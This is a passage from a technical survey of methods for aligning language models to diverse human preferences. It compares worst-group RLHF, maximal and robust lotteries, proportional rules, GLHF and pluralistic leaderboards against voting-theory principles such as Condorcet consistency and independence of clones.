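The second figure in each cell is for the subgroup that became the minority in the ten-to-one runs. The new method's advantage over those runs is 10 to 15 points for this subgroup, but it seems to have used evenly divided data, so the row with equal data is the fairer comparison. Its advantage over that row is 8, 2 and 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

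A smaller experiment with GPT-2 simulated an 80 percent majority who wanted positive film reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. Using a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case, because a review can satisfy both subgroups.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle without a separate reward model, adjusting the language model directly to favour the answers people preferred. For each subgroup, a loss measures how badly the model predicts that subgroup's choices, and the method aims to make the largest of these losses as small as possible. Each subgroup's training weight grows as its losses accumulate, and subgroups with larger weights have more influence on the next adjustment. Ramesh and colleagues note that minimising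 the largest loss is equivalent to guarding against every possible set of subgroup weights.

The worst-group method differs from giving each subgroup the same weight. In simulations where two subgroups were equally large but one was harder to learn, equal weighting changed nothing, while the worst-group method reduced the largest loss. In a test with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, it also improved results for the worst-served country. It gave extra weight to the second and fifth countries. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. A worst-served subgroup need not be a minority. The prompts named the country, though, so the model could answer differently for each one, and the test did not require a common outcome.

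Later work kept the worst-off criterion but found that small subgroups still suffer from a lack of data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with smaller minorities. The minority's results worsened as its share of the data fell, and approached parity only when that share reached about 20 percent. A method that gives a small subgroup full moral weight can still serve it badly, because a reward model fitted to few comparisons is unreliable.

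Their remedy is to use the whole dataset to learn features that all subgroups share, and each subgroup's own data only to learn how it weighs those features. In a version of the film-review task where both subgroups valued brevity, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority supplied one percent of the data. Training with the true rewards gave 0.808. On school mathematics problems, the new method did better when the minority's share was 10 percent or less, but worse at 15 percent (0.277, down from 0.317) and 20 percent (0.270, down from 0.296). Pooling seems to help mainly when a subgroup has too little data of its own. The researchers designed both tasks so that the subgroups had something in common, which real subgroups may not.

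### When subgroups score on different scales

To find the subgroup with the lowest reward, one has to compare rewards across subgroups. Suppose two subgroups score two options as follows:

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup A | 10 | 9 |
| Subgroup B | 1 | 2 |

If X is chosen with probability p, A's expected score is 9 + p and B's is 2 - p. B's score is lower for every p, so maximising the lowest score always means choosing Y, B's favourite. That may be right if the scores measure how well people's lives are going, but it is arbitrary if A's members simply tend to give higher scores. Adding 10 to both of B's scores leaves its preference unchanged, but A then has the lower score for every p, so the rule chooses X, A's favourite.

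The Bradley-Terry model, which learns rewards from comparisons, predicts a choice from the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of one subgroup's rewards does not change the model's predictions. The comparisons therefore cannot determine which subgroup has the lowest reward, and in MaxMin-RLHF the answer depends partly on how the developers set the zero point of each subgroup's scale.

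Minimising the largest regret removes the arbitrary constant. If the council chooses A's favourite option with probability p, A loses 1 - p points on average compared with getting its favourite, and B loses p. The larger loss is smallest when p is one half, so the council tosses a coin and each subgroup loses half a point on average.

Minimising the largest regret also gives priority to subgroups that a different choice could help. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which concerns AI agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, warns that a worst-case rule may focus on situations where every policy does equally badly. A regret-based rule ignores these situations because their regret is zero. Minimising the largest prediction loss, as Ramesh and colleagues do, can have the same problem as the worst-case rule. If a subgroup's members split evenly between two answers, its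 loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.69, and the subgroup may receive most of the training weight without benefiting.

But regret still depends on the units. If B multiplies its scores by ten, its regret becomes 10p, and the best lottery gives Y a probability of 10/11.

Pairwise margins avoid both problems. If everyone in A prefers X and everyone in B prefers Y, the margins are 1 and -1 whatever numbers people would have written down. Every subgroup's margins are on the same scale, and maximising the lowest guarantee again minimises the largest regret. The result is again a coin toss, which guarantees a win rate of 25 percent in each subgroup.

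Margins reflect how widely a subgroup's members agree. If 90 percent of A prefer X and only 60 percent of B prefer Y, the margins are 0.8 and 0.2 in opposite directions. The best lottery then chooses X with 80 percent probability and guarantees 42 percent in both subgroups.

Like any pairwise vote, the margins do not show how much each person cares. If B's members scored the options 1 and 100, the margins would still lead to a coin toss. More comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two alternatives and two types of user, comparisons cannot determine the ranking by average reward unless they come with information about who made them.

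Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how large the loss can be. They compare each subgroup's average utility with the best it could get from any single lottery, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1. People choose partly at random, but they pick the better answer more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. If people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73 percent of the time, a method that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee about 92 percent of the best average utility, given enough people. If they almost always make that choice, the guarantee can drop to 20 percent.

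The more consistently people choose the answer they prefer, the less can be learned from their choices about how strongly they prefer it, because someone who always chooses that answer does so whether she cares a little or a lot. To find out how much the Spanish speakers would lose, the council would have to ask them more than which answer they prefer. It could ask, for example, whether they would be able to use the service at all.

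## The case for not imposing one common outcome

The rules discussed so far all settle on one compromise for the whole population. The town council could instead let each subgroup decide for a share of the time proportional to its size, or give English and Spanish speakers different language models.

### Drawing a subgroup or a person at random

The simplest proportional rule draws a subgroup, with a probability equal to its weight, and adopts that subgroup's own maximal lottery. In the EN/ES example, EN's maximal lottery picks model 1 for certain and ES's gives each model one third. If EN has weight a, the combined lottery is

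a × (1, 0, 0) + (1 - a) × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

Drawing a subgroup with equal weights gives the lottery (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Its worst result is against model 3 in ES, where it loses by 0.6 × (2/3 - 1/6) = 0.3, a win rate of 35 percent. The robust lottery guarantees a win rate of at least 40 percent in both subgroups, so a council that only wants protection against the worst case should not choose by drawing a subgroup.

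The advantage of the draw is that small changes in group sizes change its probabilities only slightly. If two percent of the population moves from ES to EN, the chance of drawing EN rises by two percentage points and the chance of drawing ES falls by two, so at most two points of probability can move between models. When the weight of EN rises from 0.49 to 0.51, model 1's probability rises from 66.0 to 67.3 percent under the draw, compared with 49.5 to 100 percent under the maximal lottery.

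But the draw is steady only against changes in the weights. If a subgroup is almost evenly divided, a few people changing their minds can completely change its maximal lottery. Random dictatorship, which draws a person instead of a subgroup, avoids this problem because each person changes the result only by her own share. The two draws can also favour different options. In the choice between a library and a pool, with the first language group at 45 percent of the town, drawing a subgroup gives the library a 45 percent chance, because only that group has a majority for it. Drawing a resident gives it a 52.5 percent chance, equal to the share of residents who support it.

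Drawing lots also helps a minority that would lose every majority vote. If a fifth of the town always disagrees with the rest, it gets its way in about one decision in five. But fewer people are satisfied on average: 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent under majority rule. One side also gets everything in any single decision, so proportional influence, like other uses of lotteries, works best for recurring decisions or divisible goods.

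### Estimating first choices from pairwise comparisons

Random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, which pairwise data may not reveal. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two populations. In the first, a third of the people rank x over y over z, a third rank y over x over z, and a third rank z over x over y. In the second, two thirds rank x over y over z and one third rank z over y over x. In both populations, x beats y, x beats z and y beats z, each by two to one. Random dictatorship gives all three alternatives an equal chance in the first population but never selects y in the second.

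The data do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is x prefers x to every rival, so these people cannot outnumber x's supporters in any contest. Let uᵢ be the lowest share of people who prefer alternative i to any one rival. Kim and colleagues give each of the m alternatives a probability in proportion to its limit:

pᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + uₘ)

Here the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Dividing each by their sum, 4/3, gives the lottery (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). No first-choice share exceeds its limit, so every group of people with the same favourite gets at least three quarters of its proportional share. In both populations some group gets exactly three quarters, so this lottery cannot guarantee more.

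The organiser can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons. In Brandt's five-voter cycle, the limits are 40, 40 and 20 percent. They add up to 100 percent, so they must be the true shares, and the method gives the same result as random dictatorship. The maximal lottery for the same voters gave 60, 20 and 20 percent.

With many alternatives, the guarantee can be much weaker. If 20 alternatives all tie with one another, the pairwise data don't distinguish them, so the lottery gives each 5 percent. But half the population might have the same favourite while the other half ranks it last. Its supporters would then get a tenth of their proportional share, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method limited to pairwise data can guarantee more in every case. Typical cases are better, with the guarantee averaging about a third of the proportional share in simulated populations of 1,000 people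 with 20 alternatives.

The method also assumes that everyone has a favourite they would choose over every rival. The EN/ES margins violate this assumption. With equal weights, the three limits are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to only 0.9, so at least a tenth of the population has no such favourite. The same can happen on a chatbot website, where people judge different pairs of models on different prompts.

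Kim and colleagues define a group as the people who share a first choice, so nobody has to record, for example, who speaks Spanish. Spanish speakers who share a first choice get influence together with everyone else who chose the same model. If they disagree about which model is best, they have no joint claim to influence as Spanish speakers.

### Manipulation and majority winners

Kim and colleagues prove four properties of their rule:

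- *Monotonicity.* Moving an alternative up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency.* If everyone prefers x to y, then x gets at least as much probability as y. In fact y gets none, because its limit is zero.
- *Population-proportional alignment.* Each group gets at least some positive fraction of its proportional share.
- *Population-bounded manipulability.* A group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

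The limit on manipulation is loose, since it would allow a fifth of the population to reach 60 percent, but the actual gain can be much smaller. In one of the researchers' examples, 30 percent of voters rank x over y over z, 45 percent rank y over x over z, and 25 percent rank z over x over y. Borda's rule picks x, but if the 45 percent falsely rank x last, Borda's rule picks y for certain. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises y only from 36 to 45 percent, which is the group's true share of voters.

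Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 60 percent of people prefer x to y, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner gives x probability 1 and y probability 0, even though 40 percent prefer y. Kim and colleagues therefore offer an adjustable version of the proportional rule, which multiplies each limit uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ) before converting the limits to probabilities. In this example, x's probability is 60 percent when β is 0 and about 92 percent when β is 10. As β approaches infinity, the probability of selecting the Condorcet winner, if there is one, approaches 1.

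A higher β also restores sensitivity to the weights. When two alternatives are near an even split, a one-point change in support for one changes its probability by 1 + β/2 points, or six points when β is 10.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and tested how often each rule's choice would beat a film picked uniformly at random. The standard reward-based method and Nash learning won 78 and 77 percent of the time, but each left the supporters of at least one film with no chance of having it chosen. The most proportional version won only 60 percent of the time, but gave every film's supporters at least 49 percent of their proportional share on average. Groups also gained less by lying under the proportional rule, where the average gain in probability was under 0.1 points at a β of 1, compared with 6.1 points with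 the reward-based method and 1.2 with Nash learning.

The results from training a language model are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on simulated people's preferences among ten colours. Even the most proportional version gave some groups only 9 percent of their share. On a set of general prompts, where the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figure was 14 percent, compared with 13 percent for a standard training method. For groups that wanted different writing styles, it was 50 percent, compared with 38 percent. The researchers used another language model to judge which group each answer suited, so its mistakes affect these figures.

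### A shortlist with something for every large group

A leaderboard can represent several groups without a random draw, because each user can pick from the top few entries. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues consider six models, a to f, which 60 percent of users rank in alphabetical order and 40 percent in reverse. The pooled ranking puts a, b and c on top, but the 40 percent prefer d, e and f to all three. Replacing c with f would put every user's favourite in the top three.

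A list of k models passes Haghtalab and colleagues' test if no model outside it is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of the users. The list a, b, c fails because 40 percent of users, more than a third, prefer an outside model to all three. Pairwise totals cannot reveal this failure, because a population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c can produce the same totals. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask each user for several comparisons, with the number roughly proportional to the length of the list.

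The method comes within a constant factor of the standard. In one setting the factor is about 19, so the group that prefers a model outside a list of k entries may be as large as 19/k of the users. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for lists with fewer than 19 entries. In experiments with data based on LMArena, the lists came much closer to the standard than the theorem guarantees.

### Giving each subgroup its own lottery

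If the council knows which language each resident speaks, it can give English speakers model 1 and Spanish speakers an equal lottery over all three models. No opponent beats this policy in either subgroup, so it guarantees a win rate of 50 percent in both, compared with 40 percent for the best common lottery.

The council also no longer needs to know how large the subgroups are. A policy's margin over a fixed opponent in the whole town is the average of its margins in the subgroups, weighted by their sizes. So if no fixed opponent beats the policy in any subgroup, none beats it in the whole town, whatever the sizes are.

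Overlapping groups need more care, because the whole population may not be a mixture of them. For example, three equally common types of user could form two groups, one of types 1 and 2 and the other of types 2 and 3. A policy whose margins over an opponent are -1, 1 and -1 for the three types ties in both groups but loses by a third overall, because type 2 counts towards both. Brodkey and colleagues give a similar example with utilities. Including the whole population as one of the groups solves the problem.

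Overlap also makes it hard to decide what each person should get. A woman of 50 who works from home belongs to at least three groups, and the best lottery may be different for each. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate subgroup removes the conflict, but ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any members.

### How GLHF combines the groups' lotteries

Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It keeps one lottery for each group, along with a number that measures the group's influence, and updates both as people make comparisons:

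1. When a person arrives, the algorithm averages the lotteries of the groups she belongs to, giving more weight to groups with more influence.
2. She compares two alternatives. In the version that performed best, the algorithm draws one of them from her averaged lottery and picks the other at random from the rest.
3. Each of her groups moves its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser.
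4. A group gains influence if its own lottery scored better than the average she was due to receive, and loses influence if it scored worse.

The final policy gives each person the average of the lotteries she would have received across all stages of training. Within a group, an opponent's lead over the policy is its lead over the group's own lottery plus that lottery's lead over what members receive. Step 3 keeps the first of these leads small, and step 4 keeps the second small.

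With high probability, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin in any group. That margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents from the group, so it is about ten times larger for a group with one percent of the population than for the population as a whole. Adding more groups increases the margin only slightly, because the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm.

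The guarantee needs a lot of data. With four alternatives, six groups and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires nearly 200,000 respondents from a group to ensure that no opponent leads by more than 0.1 in that group. For groups of a few hundred, the bound exceeds the largest possible margin, 1, so it provides no guarantee.

### Distortion in coffee ratings and synthetic ratings

Brodkey and colleagues judge the result by its distortion. For any group:

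distortion = average utility from the group's best single lottery / average utility from the policy

A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80 percent of what its best single lottery would provide. Distortion can also be below 1. If two equally common types of people each like a different answer, any single lottery satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that gives each type its favourite satisfies everyone, so the distortion for the two types together is 0.5.

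Comparisons still reveal only limited information about utility, as described above. GLHF achieves the best possible worst-case bound in every group at once, given enough data, and does better in groups whose members agree. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1, because choosing well for that group doesn't require knowing how strongly its members feel.

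The main experiment used a public survey in which people rated four coffees. The researchers set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and kept 3,369 for the analysis. The six groups were all respondents, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each person in the training data supplied one comparison, in which the coffee she had rated higher won. The researchers used the ratings of people outside the training data as utilities. In a second experiment, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas.

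In each run, the researchers recorded the distortion of the worst-served group. The averages were:

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in a single group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 93 percent of its attainable utility from GLHF and 78 percent from Nash learning. That group would have done better with a randomly chosen coffee than with the lottery Nash learning produced for everyone. Random choice did much worse in the second study because two of the six answers were wrong.

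Choosing better comparisons does not explain GLHF's advantage, because its coffee figure rose only from 1.08 to 1.09 when it drew its pairs uniformly, as Nash learning did. The choice of groups probably helped it more, since the researchers had already explored the coffee data and deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average. They also required every lottery to stay fairly close to uniform, which limits how badly any method can serve a group. When the simulated choices were very noisy, GLHF with uniformly drawn pairs did slightly worse on the coffee data than picking at random. The coffee study shows that knowing a few attributes can help groups with unusual tastes. The second study is weaker evidence about people, because its personas may differ from one another more neatly than real readers do.

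### A small set of rankings

A separate outcome for every group can be expensive, so an organiser might prefer a few outcomes that together suit most people. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, call such a set a portfolio. They fitted 389 rankings of 52 language models to LMArena votes, one to all the votes and the others to subsets defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the model that won at least a chosen probability of winning. A simple algorithm builds the portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered, until the portfolio covers enough votes.

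The overall ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 70 percent in only about a tenth of the votes. At a somewhat lower threshold, it covered 21 percent of the votes, while a portfolio of five rankings covered more than 96 percent. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five preference clusters.

The coverage figure does not support that conclusion, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Suppose five random rankings had such wide gaps between scores that each strongly favoured one side in every contest. Each would have an even chance of being right about a given vote, so all five would be wrong only one time in 32, and together they would cover about 97 percent of votes. One such ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote. Rankings fitted to few votes tend to have wide gaps, and the researchers accepted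 slices with as few as 50 votes. One of their portfolios combines Thai prompts, creative tasks in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. A better test would choose a ranking for each vote in advance, based on the voter's language or task, and check it on votes not used for fitting.

Grouping votes by language or language family produced much wider gaps between the models' scores than grouping them by task, by time or at random. Each language group's ranking also predicted that group's votes with more confidence. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last of 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. Small groups exaggerate such differences, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the effect fits the disagreement between language groups that Khalaf and colleagues found in LMArena data, and it suggests that an organiser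 who can record only one attribute should consider language before task.

### Letting each user set the weights

A leaderboard can also let its readers set the weights. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface where users choose types of prompt, decide how much each one counts and see how the ranking changes. The weights describe each user's own needs, so nobody has to estimate the sizes of population subgroups.

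In an analysis of 135,634 LMArena judgments, about 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming. If a model wins 60 percent of comparisons on programming and 45 percent on everything else, its overall win rate with this mix is 49.5 percent. A programmer should use the 60 percent figure, and a novelist should use the 45 percent figure. The data also include more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. People still picked a winner 79 percent of the time, although the answers were often nearly the same. A user who gives greetings zero weight removes that noise from her ranking.

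A qualitative study with ten people suggested that the interface helped them look beyond the overall ranking, but did not test whether they chose better models. Narrow selections rest on fewer judgments, so a user with very specific needs may see a ranking that is largely due to chance.

### When people cannot have separate outcomes

GLHF requires people's group memberships both in training and in use. Language is usually obvious from the prompt, but age and health are not, and people may have good reasons to keep them private. In the coffee study, people who did not report an attribute were not in the groups defined by it but still belonged to the group of all respondents. Occasional mistakes do limited damage. If the council wrongly gives model 1 to a random tenth of Spanish speakers, its guaranteed win rate among them falls from 50 to 47 percent.

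Separate lotteries also leave disagreements within each group unresolved. Spanish speakers include young and old people, whose shares affect the group's margins just as the language groups' shares affect the town's. Uncertainty about the age groups' shares can change the group's maximal lottery, so the council may still want to hedge within a group.

Separate outcomes are impossible for many decisions. The council can pay for two language models, but it cannot set two speed limits for the same road or apply different building rules to neighbours according to the language they speak. It could choose such a law by lot, but everyone would then live under the result, including people who strongly opposed it. Some chatbot settings also affect people other than the user. If a chatbot helps one resident write threatening letters to another, the recipient has a stake in that setting, whichever group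 the writer belongs to.

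## Which voting principles each approach keeps and gives up

The approaches disagree even when one alternative beats all the others in the estimated population. A chooser who trusts the estimate picks that alternative for certain, while one who hedges may give some or all of the probability to another. Voting theorists judge rules by general principles, and three of these separate the approaches:

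- *Condorcet consistency.* An alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes should win for certain.
- *Independence of clones.* Adding a variant of one alternative should not change the chances of the others.
- *Population-consistency.* A lottery that is best for each of two populations should still be best when they merge.

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Independence of clones | Population-consistency |
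|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery for the reference weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust lottery | Only for an alternative unbeaten in every plausible population | Only for copies that are never better than the original | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda's rule | No | No | Yes |
| Proportional rule of Kim and colleagues | No | No | No |

Protecting every subgroup equally is the same as using the robust lottery with every mix of subgroups allowed, so the second row also applies to it. If each subgroup gets its own maximal lottery, all three principles hold within each subgroup.

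### Condorcet winners in an uncertain population

Khalaf and colleagues call an alternative a robust Condorcet winner if it ties or beats every other alternative in every plausible population. Choosing such an alternative with certainty is always a robust choice. It never has a negative margin, so its score is zero, which is the highest score any lottery can have.

A robust Condorcet winner is the only robust choice if, for each rival, there is at least one plausible population in which it beats that rival outright. Any other lottery gives some rival a positive probability. In a population where the robust Condorcet winner beats that rival, it has a positive average margin over the lottery, so the lottery scores below zero. In the EN/ES example, model 1 is the only robust choice if EN has between 50 and 70 percent of the weight.

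An alternative that wins only at the reference weights has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with a reference weight of 0.6 for EN and a radius of 0.2, the robust lottery gives model 2 a probability of 1/11, although model 1 is the Condorcet winner of the reference population.

The departure from majority rule can be much larger. Suppose a town can build a library on its north side, a library on its south side, or a swimming pool, and its residents rank the options as follows:

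| Residents | 51 percent | 49 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners | north library, south library, pool | pool, north library, south library |
| Southerners | south library, north library, pool | pool, south library, north library |

Either library beats the pool by 51 to 49, whatever the mix of residents. The council's best guess is that 55 percent are northerners, which makes the north library the Condorcet winner. But their share could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent. Across that range, the north library is guaranteed a win rate of at least 45 percent, the south library 35 percent and the pool 49 percent.

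The robust lottery builds the pool with certainty, and no other lottery does better. Suppose an opponent plays the north library in the 65 percent population a quarter of the time, and the south library in the 45 percent population the rest of the time. Against this opponent, each library has an average margin of -0.075 and the pool has -0.02, so any lottery that includes a library scores below -0.02.

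So the robust lottery can put all its probability on an alternative that loses every pairwise vote in every plausible population. A defender can reply that the pool always loses narrowly, while the north library might lose to the south library by ten points. That is a good reply if a narrow defeat matters less than a heavy one, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the town should build what a majority wants, since the council knows that a majority prefers either library to the pool.

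### Which alternatives a robust lottery always excludes

Khalaf and colleagues prove that a robust lottery never includes an alternative y if some x has a higher margin than y against every opponent in every plausible population. Moving y's probability to x would raise the lottery's margin against every opponent, and therefore its score.

Neither library excludes the pool in this way. If northerners make up 65 percent of the town, the south library loses to the north library by 0.3, but the pool loses to it by only 0.02. If they make up 45 percent, the north library loses to the south library by 0.1, and the pool loses to it by less.

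The theorem also requires x to do strictly better against every opponent, so a robust lottery can still include an alternative that everyone ranks below another. Suppose the council adds a smaller pool that everyone ranks just below the original one. Both pools lose to the libraries by 0.02, so the theorem does not apply. A lottery with 98 percent on the original pool and 2 percent on the smaller one also scores -0.02, so it is robust, even though everyone would prefer to move the 2 percent to the original. A maximal lottery would never include the smaller pool. An organiser who uses robust lotteries should break ties between them by excluding such alternatives.

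### Adding inferior copies

Developers often release several versions of the same language model, and a good rule should not reward them for adding more versions to the list. Khalaf and colleagues define a weaker clone of an alternative i as an added alternative whose margin is no higher than i's against every opponent, including i itself. They prove that taking a robust lottery for the expanded list and adding the probability of any weaker clones to that of i gives a robust lottery for the original list.

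Moving probability from a clone to i cannot lower the lottery's margin over any opponent, so the chooser gains nothing from the clones. The clones do not help the opponent either, because every alternative does at least as well against a weaker clone of i as against i. The best possible score therefore stays the same. If the original robust lottery is unique, the probabilities of all the other alternatives also stay the same. For example, if every mix of EN and ES is plausible and the developer of model 3 adds ten old versions of it, the robust lottery still gives model 1 a probability of two thirds and model 2 a probability of one third.

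Borda's rule fails this test. In the earlier five-person colour vote, blue would win if only red and blue were available. Adding green, which everyone ranks just below red, makes red the winner.

### Clones that divide the subgroups

In a footnote, Khalaf and colleagues call their result strictly stronger than standard clone invariance because it also covers copies that do worse than the original. But their result requires the copy to be no better than the original in any plausible population, while the standard principle also covers copies that some subgroups prefer to the original.

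The two libraries are clones in the standard sense, since every resident ranks them next to each other. If only the north site is available, the library beats the pool in every population and the robust lottery selects the library. When the council adds the south site, the robust lottery selects the pool instead, because the council cannot tell which site most residents prefer. The maximal lottery for the reference weights selects the north library in both cases.

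The council could avoid this by first choosing between a library and a pool, and then choosing the site. A robust lottery for the second step gives the north site a probability of 75 percent and guarantees a win rate of 46.25 percent, compared with 49 percent for the pool. The guarantee is 2.75 points lower, but the town gets the kind of building that a majority wants. However, someone has to decide which options count as variants of each other.

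Among the proportional rules, random dictatorship gives the pool a probability of 49 percent whether there is one library site or two. Brandl and colleagues point out that it fails only the stricter principle they use, which also governs how clones share their probability. The rule of Kim and colleagues, which bases each alternative's probability on its weakest pairwise result, lets clones affect the other alternatives' probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer x to y, so y has a probability of 40 percent. If a clone of x enters and everyone is equally likely to prefer either version, each version gets a limit of 0.5 and y keeps its limit of 0.4. Dividing by the total of 1.4 lowers y's probability to 29 percent.

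Perfect clones are rare in large elections because a few voters will usually rank another candidate between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices, and ranked pairs both satisfy independence of clones when the clones are perfect. With four or more candidates, both can violate it when the clones are imperfect, however small the share of voters who separate them. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure skating, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the outcome.

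Maximal lotteries can be just as sensitive to a near-copy. When EN has a weight of 0.51, model 1 beats model 3 by 0.012 and gets all the probability. Suppose the developer of model 3 adds a version that does 0.02 better against model 1 and is otherwise identical. The new version beats model 1 by 0.008, which creates a cycle, and model 1's probability falls to just under 50 percent. For robust lotteries too, adding a copy that does at most 0.02 better than the original against any opponent can change the best guaranteed margin by at most 0.02, but the lottery may change a lot.

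### Merging two populations

Brandl and colleagues argue for population-consistency as a safeguard against a planner who divides the electorate strategically. Maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet consistency.

Brandt, Dong and Peters show in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) that with three candidates and at least eight voters, every rule without lotteries that selects Condorcet winners sometimes violates reinforcement, a slightly stronger form of population-consistency.

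*Split Cycle*, a 2020 paper on a voting rule of that name, questions whether reinforcement is worth keeping, with an example along these lines. Among six voters, two rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and two rank c over a over b. The three candidates are in symmetrical positions, so a fair rule has to declare a tie. Among three more voters, two rank b over a over c and one ranks a over b over c, so b wins. Since b is among the winners in both groups, reinforcement requires b to win when they merge. But in the merged group, a beats both b and c by five votes to four. *Split Cycle* asks why a rule that has all nine ballots should be bound by its choices from only some of them.

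Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict because the two groups have no maximal lottery in common. The first group's only maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of one third, and the second group's gives b a probability of one.

### Why robust lotteries fail when populations merge

Khalaf and colleagues prove with three alternatives that a robust lottery for two separate populations need not be robust for their mixture. Their margin matrices fit the following story. Two equally large towns, West and East, each have an uncertain population. There are three possible kinds of resident:

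- P residents rank 3 over 2 over 1.
- Q residents rank 2 over 3 over 1.
- R residents are evenly divided between those who rank 2 over 1 over 3 and those who rank 1 over 3 over 2.

West contains P and Q residents, and East contains P and R residents, both in unknown shares. The lottery (0, 1/2, 1/2) is a robust choice in both towns. It can lose by 1/2 to alternative 3 if everyone is P, to alternative 2 if everyone is Q, and to alternative 1 if everyone is R.

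No lottery guarantees a margin above -1/2 in either town. In an all-P town, a lottery's margin against 3 is the probability it gives to 3, minus 1, so the guarantee would require a probability above one half for 3. In West, an all-Q population would require the same for 2, but 2 and 3 cannot both have a probability above one half. In East, an all-R population would require a probability below one half for 3, because everyone there prefers 1 to 3.

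When the towns merge, the worst case must occur at one of four extremes:

| West and East | Lowest margin of (0, 1/2, 1/2) | Lowest margin of (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| All P and all P | -1/2 | -1/3 |
| All Q and all P | 0 | 0 |
| All P and all R | -1/4 | -1/6 |
| All Q and all R | -1/4 | -1/3 |

The second lottery guarantees -1/3 (a win rate of 33.3 percent), the highest score any lottery can guarantee, while the first guarantees only -1/2 (25 percent). P residents could still fill the whole merged town, but Q and R residents could now each fill at most half of it, so it makes sense to give more probability to alternative 3, which P residents like best.

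Khalaf and colleagues reply that population-consistency is the wrong test for a worst-case rule, since merging can change which population is the worst. They prove a weaker result instead. If some lottery is robust for both populations, and the first forms a share λ of the merged one, then

best score after merging ≥ λ × (first best score) + (1 - λ) × (second best score)

In the example, this means that -1/3 is at least -1/2. The proof shows that the shared lottery itself meets this bound. West and East could therefore keep (0, 1/2, 1/2) after merging without violating any guarantee about its worst result, although a better lottery would be available.

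Losing consistency therefore does little harm to a chooser who hedges because she is unsure of the weights. Each town chose its lottery to guard against particular dangers, and merging the towns reduces some of those dangers. Taking this into account is the same kind of improvement that *Split Cycle* defends.

For a chooser who wants to protect every subgroup equally, merging can mean combining two lists of protected subgroups without averaging their preferences. A lottery that is best for each list is then best for the combined list, because its new score is the lower of its two old scores and no other lottery can score higher on the list where that lower score occurs. She therefore keeps the form of consistency that matters to her. By contrast, the rule of Kim and colleagues can fail consistency when populations merge. An alternative may face a different strongest rival in each population,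 so its weakest result improves when the two are averaged.

Under instant runoff, a candidate can win in each of two groups of voters but lose when their ballots are combined, which is called the reinforcement paradox. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, examined 416 real elections reduced to three candidates. In 103 of them, one could divide the ballots so that a losing candidate won both parts. But this allows any division, however contrived. An earlier study that simulated two separate electorates and merged them found the paradox in about 0.02 percent of cases.

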